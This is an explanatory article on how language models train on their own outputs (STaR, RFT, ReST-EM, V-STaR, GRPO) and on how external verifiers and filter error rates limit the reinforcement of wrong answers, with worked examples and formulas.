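# External verification as a brake on error reinforcement in language model self-improvement

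## How a language model trains on its own outputs

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token) and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one token at a time. Developers first train the model on text that people wrote. They can then train it on its own output, which researchers call self-improvement. They do this mainly because expert-written solutions are expensive, while a model can generate as many attempts as the hardware allows. Some of those attempts are wrong. Error reinforcement occurs when a wrong output enters the training data and the model becomes more likely to produce it in the next round.

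In each round of a self-improvement loop, a model generates outputs, a filter selects or scores them, and training adjusts the model to the result. The filter is whatever decides which outputs training keeps or rewards, and it is the usual safeguard against error reinforcement. The definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop runs without continuous human supervision and that each round builds on the last. It allows outside components such as a separate verifier, so a model that practises against an answer key still counts as self-improving.

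### One round on one problem

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates training with a word problem in which Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 and gives 1 away. The model must work out that 4 remain.

The round begins with sampling, in which the model writes several solutions, say eight. The solutions differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. Suppose three end in 4, four end in 5 because they leave out the gift, and one ends in 6 because it adds the gift instead of subtracting it. In this example, the filter then compares each final answer with the gold answer, the reference answer stored with the problem and treated as correct, so it accepts three solutions and rejects five. Training then changes the model's parameters so that text like the three accepted solutions becomes more probable.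 In practice, a round covers many problems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 outputs for each.

After the update the model samples again, and perhaps five solutions out of eight now end in 4. Because these samples come from the changed model, the solutions the filter accepted in one round affect the ones it receives in the next. Fresh sampling also has a practical benefit. In *DeepSeekMath*, training on outputs from the current model worked about as well early on as training on outputs from the starting model, and clearly better later.

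A common measure of progress is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Estimating it from only k samples gives noisy results, so evaluators generate a larger number n, count the correct ones c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct solutions out of eight, pass@1 is 37.5% and pass@2 is about 64%. The two ends of the scale measure different things. Pass@1 shows how reliably the model solves a problem at the first attempt, while pass@k at a large k shows whether it can reach a correct solution at all. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the most common answer among K samples but left pass@K where it was. That pattern suggests that training made solutions more frequent which the model could already find.

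### Two ways to use a verdict

The simpler way is to fine-tune the model on the accepted outputs and discard the rest, as the early method STaR does. In the apple problem, the three solutions ending in 4 become ordinary training examples, and the five rejected ones have no direct effect on the model.

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected outputs. Each output receives a reward, and the update makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe Tülu 3 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular.

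DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* had introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO judges each output against the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the output receives this number as its weight. In the apple problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each correct solution therefore gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The correct solutions get the larger number because they are the rarer kind in this group.

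*DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO, which also pushes the model away from wrong outputs, beat fine-tuning on freshly sampled correct outputs. But its GRPO runs also used graded scores from a trained reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that push. Zhu and colleagues tested learning from correct and wrong outputs separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on 7,500 problems, once only reinforcing its correct outputs and once only penalizing its wrong ones. Reinforcing correct outputs alone improved pass@1 but made pass@k worse than before training for k above 8. Penalizing wrong outputs alone improved pass@k up to k = 256 and often matched full reinforcement learning.

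The second result is possible because penalising a wrong answer shifts probability to the other answers, even though the penalty doesn't identify the right one. When training lowers the probability of 5, the other answers gain roughly in proportion to the probability they already have, so 4 gains about three times as much as 6. This works well if the right answer is already the most likely alternative. Both models that Zhu and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen family and were already strong at mathematics, so the finding may not carry over to a model with less accurate initial probabilities.

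The effect of a filter's mistakes also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reinforce a wrong output that the filter accepts. When the filter rejects a correct output, fine-tuning leaves it out of the training data, while reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to produce it.

### Why identical rewards produce no update

If all eight solutions earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the model nothing to learn from. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

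*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows exactly how the update depends on the split between correct and wrong outputs. If k of the G outputs sampled for a problem earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the update points from the average wrong output towards the average correct one, scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. This factor is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group, in which all outputs are correct or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight give no signal. Across Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

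*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that problems with only correct answers became more common as training went on. It addresses this by discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends the same step but notes that the discarded attempts still use computing time.

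A group produces no update when all its solutions receive the same reward, whether they are right or wrong. If all eight solutions to the apple problem end in 5, for example, they all fail the check against the gold answer and the model learns nothing from them. Even a perfect check therefore cannot correct an error unless at least one attempt is correct.

### How a wrong label strengthens itself

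The worry about training a model on its own outputs is older than language models. In classical self-training, engineers train a classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to predict labels for many unlabelled ones, and train it further on those predictions, known as pseudo-labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) gave the standard account of what goes wrong. Some pseudo-labels are incorrect, and training on them makes the network more confident in the same errors, which it then repeats. They call this confirmation bias, a term they took from earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Tarvainen and Valpola.

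Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 500 labelled images, plain pseudo-labelling ended with an error of 52.44%, while a network trained on the labelled images alone had an error of about 44%. The pseudo-labels therefore seem to have done net harm, though the comparison is approximate because the first figure comes from validation images and the second from test images. With 4,000 labelled images, the starting classifier was better and produced better labels for its own training, and the error was 11.40% with pseudo-labels and about 19% without them.

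One remedy that bears directly on external verification is to include more true labels in each batch. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, a typical batch held only one image with a true label. Arazo and colleagues set a minimum of 16 per batch by repeating the labelled images they already had, and the error fell to 35.08%. Adding mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and so limits the network's confidence, reduced the error to 13.68%, again without new labels.

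A language model can label its own problems in much the same way. One common method replaces the gold answer with the majority label, the most frequent final answer among the model's samples. In the apple problem, the majority label is 5. GRPO then gives the four solutions ending in 5 an advantage of +1 and the other four, including all three correct ones, an advantage of −1. An even split produces the largest update a group can give, and here that update trains the model toward the wrong answer.

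He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the result as a rich-get-richer dynamic. In their analysis, the ideal update under a majority reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant, whether or not that answer is right, and each actual update moves the model part of the way there. If every round doubled the odds, the answer 5 would go from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, while the correct answer would fall from 37.5% to about 8%.

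### Telling external from internal filters

A filter provides external verification if its verdict can change while the probabilities the model assigns stay the same. A filter that checks solutions against a gold answer meets this test, because correcting a misprint in the answer key changes which solutions pass without changing the model. A filter that uses a majority label is an internal signal, because its verdict depends only on the model's probabilities and the luck of which samples are drawn. He et al. similarly distinguish external rewards from "intrinsic" ones, which they derive from a model's certainty or from agreement among its samples.

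| Filter | What decides the verdict | Can it change while the model's beliefs stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | The answer stored with the problem | Yes |
| Tests that people wrote | The result of running the program | Yes |
| Proof checker | The rules of a formal logic | Yes |
| Tests that the model wrote | Running the program, against results the model expects | Partly |
| The model judging its own work | The model's response to a checking prompt | Hardly |
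| Majority label | Agreement among the model's samples | No |
| Confidence | The model's own probabilities | No |

The test is whether a label is independent of the model, not whether it is accurate. A misprinted answer key is external but wrong, and a majority label may well be right on easy problems even though it comes from the model's own outputs.

The middle rows need more care. When a model writes its own tests, running them will still catch a program that crashes, however confident the model was. But the model also supplies the expected results, so if it misinterprets the task, the same error can end up in both the program and the test, and the program will pass.

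A model that judges its own work is closer to the internal end of the spectrum. He et al. count this case as external because checking is often much easier than solving. In their example, the puzzle Countdown, the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes search, but checking one takes only a line of arithmetic, so the model may well reject an answer it was inclined to write. The verdict still comes from the same parameters that produced the answer. A calculator's verdicts would not have depended on the prompt or the model, but in their experiments a small base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

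### The two questions that decide a filter's value

The first is how many errors get through. In the apple problem, checking against the gold answer rejected all five wrong solutions, while checking against the majority label accepted four of them and rejected every correct one. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a filter accepts, was zero with the gold answer and 80% with the majority label. The leaked share, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, was zero and 100%. Real filters fall between these extremes, and their leaked share depends on the model as well as the check.

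The second question is whether a verifier removes only the errors it can detect and leaves training to reinforce the others. Suppose a ninth solution ignores the two apples Alice bought, adds the one she gave away, and arrives at 3 + 1 = 4. A check of the final answer accepts it. Gupta and Joshi note that such a solution is a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. He and colleagues reply in effect that a compiler or proof checker does not become less reliable as the model improves, whereas an internal signal shifts with the model. That is an advantage, but a fixed check also keeps missing the same kinds of error. Whether the verifier has only moved the bias to those errors depends on how often the model makes them and whether training makes them more frequent.

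## How to count the errors a filter lets through

The number of errors that get past a filter depends on its false-positive rate, a, its false-negative rate, b, and the model's accuracy, p, which is the probability that a single output is correct. A share p(1 − b) of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and accepted. The leaked share is therefore

leaked share = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − b)]

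Suppose a filter accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, so a = 0.05 and b = 0.10. The table shows what it accepts from 1,000 outputs at different levels of accuracy.

| Model accuracy p | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Leaked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |

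With the same filter, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is about ten times as high at 5% accuracy as at 50%, because a hard problem produces more wrong outputs and fewer correct ones. At 5% accuracy, reducing false positives helps more than reducing false negatives. Removing all false negatives only lowers the wrong share from 51% to 49%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% lowers it to 17%.

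Sampling more outputs doesn't reduce the leaked share either. If a system samples until the filter accepts something, the chance that the accepted output is correct converges to one minus the leaked share (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025). *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) splits the chance of success into two factors, the probability that the filter accepts anything and the probability that an accepted output is correct. More samples raise only the first. At 5% accuracy, the example filter accepts at least one of eight outputs about 54% of the time and at least one of 64 almost always, but in both cases the accepted output is correct only 49% of the time.

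Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same formula for a filter with no false negatives and prove that the leaked share rises as accuracy falls. They also checked this on mathematics problems, grouped by how many attempts the model needed to get at least one response accepted by the verifier and another rejected. Human experts re-graded a sample of the accepted responses and judged that 28% were wrongly accepted on problems that needed two attempts, 35% at three or four attempts, and 49% at five to eight. Two language models did the same re-grading. One found roughly half as many errors as the experts and the other about a quarter, so an audit by a model may badly understate the leak.

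The leak rises with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but more slowly than a constant false-positive rate implies. If the pass rate is one over the number of attempts, as Rao and colleagues estimate it, a leak of 28% at two attempts implies 84% at four. They acknowledge that the constant rate is a simplification and that real rates vary with the problem.

For fine-tuning, the leaked share also predicts how much the model gains. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a small model on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems and varied only the share that passed every test. Accuracy on new problems rose by 7.4 percentage points when all the solutions were correct, by 3.6 when half were, and by 1.9 when a quarter were. The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. Hiding three quarters of the correct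 solutions on each problem made no measurable difference as long as the training set stayed the same size. False negatives had a larger effect under GRPO, which also learns from rejected outputs.

### What one round does to the odds

Repeated rounds are easier to follow in odds, the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

odds after = odds before × (1 − b)/a

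For the example filter the factor is 0.90/0.05 = 18. At 5% accuracy the odds are 1 to 19 before filtering and 18 to 19 after. If training makes the model produce correct and wrong outputs in exactly the proportions the filter accepted, its accuracy rises from 5% to 49% in the first round, 94% in the second and 99.7% in the third. A filter can therefore accept more wrong outputs than correct ones in the first round and still remove nearly all the errors in later rounds.

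This round is idealised because a real update goes only part of the way. The calculation also treats each problem separately, but the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a method it learns on one problem, sound or not, can affect its answers to others.

The most important assumption is that the filter's errors don't depend on the kind of output. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and note that real verifiers can violate it, for example when a particular phrase makes false positives more likely. Suppose 5% of the wrong outputs share one mistake that the filter always accepts, and the filter rejects every other wrong output. Its false-positive rate is still 5% at the start, but the later rounds go differently than they would if its errors didn't depend on the kind of output.

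| Round | Accuracy if false positives are spread evenly | Accuracy if they all share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 46% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 43% |

After the first round, the only wrong outputs left are those with the shared mistake, so the false-positive rate is now 100%. The factor drops to 0.90/1 = 0.9, and accuracy begins to fall. The initial error rates would not have distinguished the two filters.

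### Why the sign of Youden's index matters

The odds improve when (1 − b)/a is greater than 1, which means that the filter accepts correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Youden's index, which statisticians have used since 1950, measures the difference between the two acceptance rates:

J = 1 − a − b

J is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.85 for the example filter. The odds of a correct output rise when J is positive and fall when it is negative. In the apple problem, J was −0.8 because the majority label led the filter to accept 80% of the wrong solutions and reject all the correct ones.

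J is zero for a filter that accepts items at random, and also for one that accepts everything. Zhou and colleagues tested a filter that accepted almost everything. They asked a model to write complete game projects and applied a lenient check, which only opened and closed each project. It accepted 887 of 888 projects, but only 73 of those launched without an error. With a clean launch as the standard, the lenient check had a J of about 0.001, and its leaked share was 92%, the same as the share of broken projects before filtering. After training on projects that passed this check, the model's rate of clean launches on new kinds of game went from 8.8% to 8.6%. Training on the same amount of data from the strict check raised it to 13.6%.

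In reinforcement learning, J sets the strength of the signal. Cai and colleagues show that the average reward is a for a wrong output and a + J for a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the common part a and leaves the gap J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this to derive how accuracy on one problem changes during GRPO training. With p as the probability of a correct output, their equation becomes

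dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive while p lies between 0 and 1, so J alone decides whether accuracy rises or falls. Other things being equal, a smaller positive J only makes learning slower, a prediction that their experiments with artificial noise partly support. Rad and colleagues add that a and b may drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction at that moment.

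Filters with the same J can have different leaked shares. A filter with a = 0.15 and b = 0 has the same J as the example filter, 0.85, but at 5% accuracy, 74% of what it accepts is wrong, compared with 51% for the example filter. A filter with a = 0 and b = 0.15 also has a J of 0.85, but it accepts no errors.

Two filters with the same values of a and b can produce different updates. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows this for errors that affect a whole group of outputs at once. Suppose a and b are both 0.10. If one random event flips every verdict in the group, the update is right 90% of the time and reversed 10% of the time. If independent events flip the verdicts on correct and on wrong outputs, the update is right 81% of the time and reversed 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases, all the rewards are identical, so there is no update.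 The average signal is 0.8 with either kind of error.

J can also be negative on some problems even when its average is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a weak set of program tests whose overall J was well above zero. As the theory predicts, wrong programs did not become more common during training. But close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks.

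### Four levels of error

Published error rates often measure different things. An error can be in a problem's label, the reward for one output, the reasoning behind a correct answer, or the mix of problems left after filtering.

| Level | Example from the apple problem | What a rate at this level counts |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The answer key lists 5 instead of 4 | Problems |
| Reward | The filter rejects "four" because it expects "4" | Outputs |
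| Reasoning | A solution reaches 4 by computing 3 + 1 | Outputs with the right answer |
| Mix of problems | Easier problems supply most of the accepted solutions | Each problem's share of the training data |

Labels and rewards are easy to confuse when the model supplies its own labels. *TTRL* (2025), which introduced a method for training on majority labels, treats the vote and the rewards as separate steps. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a majority label can be wrong either because the model's most probable answer is wrong or because the sample was too small and another answer won by chance. Drawing more samples helps only with the second problem.

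A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards, because a wrong output that differs from the label correctly gets no reward. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which studies a method that gives the model its rewards as text, calls this a "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the majority labels were right for only 16.56% of problems, yet 71.71% of the rewards were right.

High reward accuracy doesn't make the accepted outputs reliable. Suppose two of eight outputs share a wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but six of the eight rewards (75%) are right, because the six outputs that don't match the label are wrong and earn no reward. Both of the outputs that earn a reward are also wrong, so the leaked share is 100%.

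Right answers reached through faulty reasoning need a separate count. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a manual check of solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open model, had reached the right answer to school-level word problems. The reasoning was sound in all 30 solutions to problems the model usually solved, and in 27 of 30 solutions to problems it solved 10–25% of the time. The samples are too small to establish a trend. Rao and colleagues were also concerned with faulty reasoning behind right answers, so their human figures may include such errors and should not be compared with a false-positive rate for final answers.

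Filtering can change the mix of problems in the training data even if every accepted output is correct. If a model produces equal numbers of outputs for a problem it gets right 50% of the time and one it gets right 5% of the time, the harder problem supplies only 9% of the training data after a perfect filter. With the example filter it supplies 16%, but about half of that is wrong. The leaked share for the two problems together is 13%, which is too high for the easier problem and far too low for the harder one.

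Rates at the same level may still have different denominators. Cai and colleagues cite a finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker rejected were correct. This is a share of rejected responses, whereas the false-negative rate is a share of correct ones. If the checker accepted no wrong responses, 38% would imply a false-negative rate of about 15% for a model that is right 80% of the time, and about 61% for one that is right half the time.

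### Why a measured rate may not last

Researchers usually measure a and b on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs the filter receives. Even if a and b stay constant, the leaked share falls as the model improves. Plesner and colleagues therefore caution against ranking two judges by their precision (one minus the leaked share) during training, because each judge graded a different model's outputs.

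A filter's error rates can also change with the model whose solutions it judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B had a false-positive rate of 32% on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on solutions by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models contradicted themselves more often, which made their errors easier to spot, while stronger models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Even if Qwen2.5-72B had accepted every correct solution, its J would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.17.

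False negatives were more common on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that judges rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The judges tended to compare responses with an answer they had worked out themselves, and that answer was more often wrong on hard problems. If b rose from 0.10 to 0.49 in the worked example at 5% accuracy, the leaked share would rise from 51% to 65%.

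This evidence comes from comparing different models, not from following one model through training, and it concerns judges without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize a similar drift for checkers that have a reference answer. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

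## Keeping only solutions that reach the known answer

The simplest external filter for reasoning checks whether a solution ends in the known answer. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds a self-improvement loop around this check. It starts with many questions that have known answers but very few worked solutions, and has the model write the missing solutions.

### One round of STaR

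1. The researchers write a few example questions with worked reasoning and place them in front of every training question. This is called few-shot prompting. The model continues the pattern by writing its own reasoning, or rationale, followed by an answer.
2. The model writes one solution per question by greedy decoding, which means it always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.
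3. The filter compares the final answer with the gold answer and discards the solution if they differ. It doesn't check the reasoning.
4. Training fine-tunes the original pre-trained model on the accepted solutions.
5. The newly trained model answers the questions again, and the process repeats until accuracy stops rising.

The full version also gives the model a second attempt at each question it got wrong, with the correct answer as a hint.

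In step 4, Zelikman and colleagues start training from the original model every time to avoid overfitting. Restarting also affects how errors persist. A flawed solution that passes the filter influences the next model, but it stays in the training data only if that model writes something similar and the filter accepts it again. If training continued from the latest model instead, the effects of every earlier round would remain in its parameters.

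### Why the filter amounts to a policy gradient

A policy gradient is the basic update in reinforcement learning. It changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. For one problem, let p(o) be the probability of output o, and let R(o) be 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 if not. The expected reward J is the probability that the filter accepts an output:

J = Σ p(o) R(o)

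The sum covers all possible outputs. Its gradient, written ∇, is

∇J = Σ R(o) ∇p(o) = Σ p(o) R(o) ∇log p(o)

The second step uses the identity ∇p = p ∇log p to write the gradient as a sum weighted by p(o). This sum is an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled output, the program computes the direction that makes the output more probable, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results.

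Weighting outputs by a reward of 0 or 1 is the same as filtering them. Rejected outputs have no effect on training, and accepted outputs count as they would in ordinary fine-tuning.

Zelikman and colleagues name two ways STaR only approximates this gradient. First, it uses greedy decoding instead of random sampling, which makes the estimate less noisy but explores fewer solutions. In the apple problem, the greedy solution could easily end in 5, and the problem would supply no training example even though three of the eight random samples were correct. Second, STaR takes many training steps on the same batch of solutions, while the formula assumes new samples after every step. STaR also departs from the formula by restarting from the original model, so from the second round on, the solutions come from a different model than the one training starts from.

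### What STaR achieved

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J was 36.6% accurate using few-shot prompting with reasoning. STaR raised this to 68.8% without the hinted second attempt and 72.5% with it. GPT-J reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning, and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% with the same kind of training. The STaR figures may be slightly high, since Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result.

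Accuracy on adding numbers with up to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. GPT-J had started below 1% on two-digit sums. The best accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, was only 10.7%, up from 3.1% with few-shot prompting.

The low GSM8K result is probably due more to GPT-J than to the loop. A year later LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size, reached 35.9% after fine-tuning on the human-written solutions alone. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

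### More samples and fewer rounds

Later methods kept the check against a known answer but changed the sampling and training. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which draws many solutions per problem in a single round. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used a method called ReST-EM, which runs a few large rounds. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also used the rejected solutions.

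| Method | Solutions sampled per problem | What the filter checks | What is trained | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 | Final answer | Original model, on the latest accepted solutions | 16 on addition, 36 or more on GSM8K |
| RFT | 100 | Final answer and each calculation | Original model, on human and accepted solutions | 1 |
| ReST-EM | 32 in mathematics, 64 in programming | Final answer or program tests | Original model, on the latest accepted solutions | 3 in mathematics, 1 in programming before accuracy fell |
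| V-STaR | 16 per round | Final answer or program tests | Original model, on human solutions and all accepted so far, plus a separate verifier | 3, with almost no gain from a fourth |

In RFT, accuracy depended more on the number of different correct solutions than on the total number of correct solutions. After fine-tuning on human solutions, LLaMA-7B produced about 53 correct solutions per training question in 100 attempts, but these contained only about five distinct lists of equations. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each list, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Training with all the duplicates took much longer and gave similar accuracy.

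The larger LLaMA-33B did not benefit from RFT, with an accuracy of 54.6% before and 54.5% after. It produced about 89 correct solutions per question, but fewer than three of them were distinct. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, saying the model had learned the training questions so well that it kept writing nearly the same solution. More sampling brought diminishing returns for the smaller models. Three samples per question improved their accuracy by about 2 points, and 100 samples by 5 or 6.

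Zelikman and colleagues had earlier found that sampling more varied solutions made STaR worse, because more of them reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. But RFT and ReST-EM both improved their models while sampling at a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.7, one of the values that had failed with STaR. Both methods used stronger models, and RFT also checked the calculations. Either difference could explain the better results, but neither paper tests this.

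ReST-EM takes its name from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two steps. The first step defines a target, here the model's own output distribution restricted to outputs the filter accepts, and the second trains the model to match it. Together, these steps form the idealised round from the odds calculation above. In theory, each round raises a lower bound on the probability that the filter accepts an output, but this guarantee covers only the training problems and only acceptance by the filter.

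Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and 2,342 programming problems from APPS. Accuracy on both sets of training problems rose with every round. On new mathematics problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and on new programming problems, accuracy fell in the second. They suspect that the models overfit the smaller set of programming problems.

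Fresh samples still helped somewhat in mathematics. The largest PaLM 2 model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. The margin is small, and Singh and colleagues don't report repeated runs. Restarting from the original model gave similar accuracy on APPS to continuing from the latest one, but worked substantially better on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

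### Putting rejected solutions to use

V-STaR trains its generator only on accepted solutions, as STaR does. It also trains a second model, the verifier, on pairs of correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, so that the verifier assigns a higher probability to the correct one. For a new problem, the generator writes many candidate solutions and the verifier picks one.

Hosseini and colleagues report that V-STaR, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models, scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 higher in programming than earlier self-improvement and verification methods. Part of its advantage over the self-improvement methods comes from extra computation at test time, since V-STaR chose from 64 candidates while those methods had one attempt. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, a fourth round added only 0.3 points.

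V-STaR uses known answers and program tests, not its learned verifier, to decide which solutions enter the training data, so the verifier's mistakes cannot feed into the next round. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to choose among the correct solutions during training, and found no substantial gain. But V-STaR keeps accepted solutions from all earlier rounds, so a flawed solution that passes once stays in the data, even if later models would no longer write it.

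### Filtering between stages of reinforcement learning

Recent systems often use rejection sampling as one of several training stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand example conversations, reinforcement learning, rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, fixed rules check mathematical answers and test cases check programs.

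The rejection-sampling stage takes solutions from the model that the first period of reinforcement learning produced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, puts the resulting dataset at about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests. DeepSeek runs this stage once. Its published scores before and after the stage show where the model improved:

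| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6% | 44.8% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9% | 86.4% |

DeepSeek attributes the large gain in code editing to the general text and software engineering data it added at this stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much the filtered solutions contributed. One of the two mathematics scores rose and the other fell. The second period of reinforcement learning then raised both slightly, to 79.8% and 97.3%.

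Other developers have adopted similar recipes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B. More recently, in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), developers report on their model that handles images and text for physical tasks. They say they added the extra stage because reinforcement learning is an expensive way to extend reasoning to many more questions. After the first period of reinforcement learning, they use the model to write four solutions per question, then filter the solutions and train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on those that remain. That copy then enters the second period of reinforcement learning.

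The filter in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* checks more than final answers. A language model scores the reasoning for coherence, repetition and use of the image, and the developers favour questions on which the remaining solutions agree. Scoring the reasoning can catch faults that an answer key misses, but it relies on another model's judgement. Agreement between solutions is an internal signal, so a shared error can look like a reliable answer.

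### What reinforcement learning adds by using failures

Rejected outputs don't contribute to STaR's gradient, while RLVR with GRPO makes them less likely. In theory, both have the same goal. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong output add up to 1, so the direction that raises one fastest also lowers the other fastest. With unlimited fresh samples, learning only from successes would therefore produce the same average update on a given problem as learning only from failures.

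In practice, a model learns from a limited number of samples and often reuses them. Repeated training on a few correct solutions concentrates probability on those particular texts, which may help explain why pass@k fell when Zhu and colleagues reinforced only correct outputs.

Researchers disagree on how much the failures matter. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT, which trains only on accepted outputs, performed competitively with GRPO. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found that GRPO did clearly better than RFT. The study used both methods to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on the same counting problems, each with a single whole-number answer, and with the same check. In the main comparison, on 73 problems that the model could sometimes solve, GRPO raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3% to 77.8%, while RFT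 left it at 66.9%. On two other sets of problems, with equal numbers of samples, GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 points.

The two findings are compatible because RAFT draws new solutions from the current model in every iteration, while Chaudhry's RFT used one set of solutions from the starting model. When he ran RFT for three rounds with new samples each time, accuracy rose to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. This result is only suggestive, since running the same evaluation on a different machine could change a score by up to 2.3 points.

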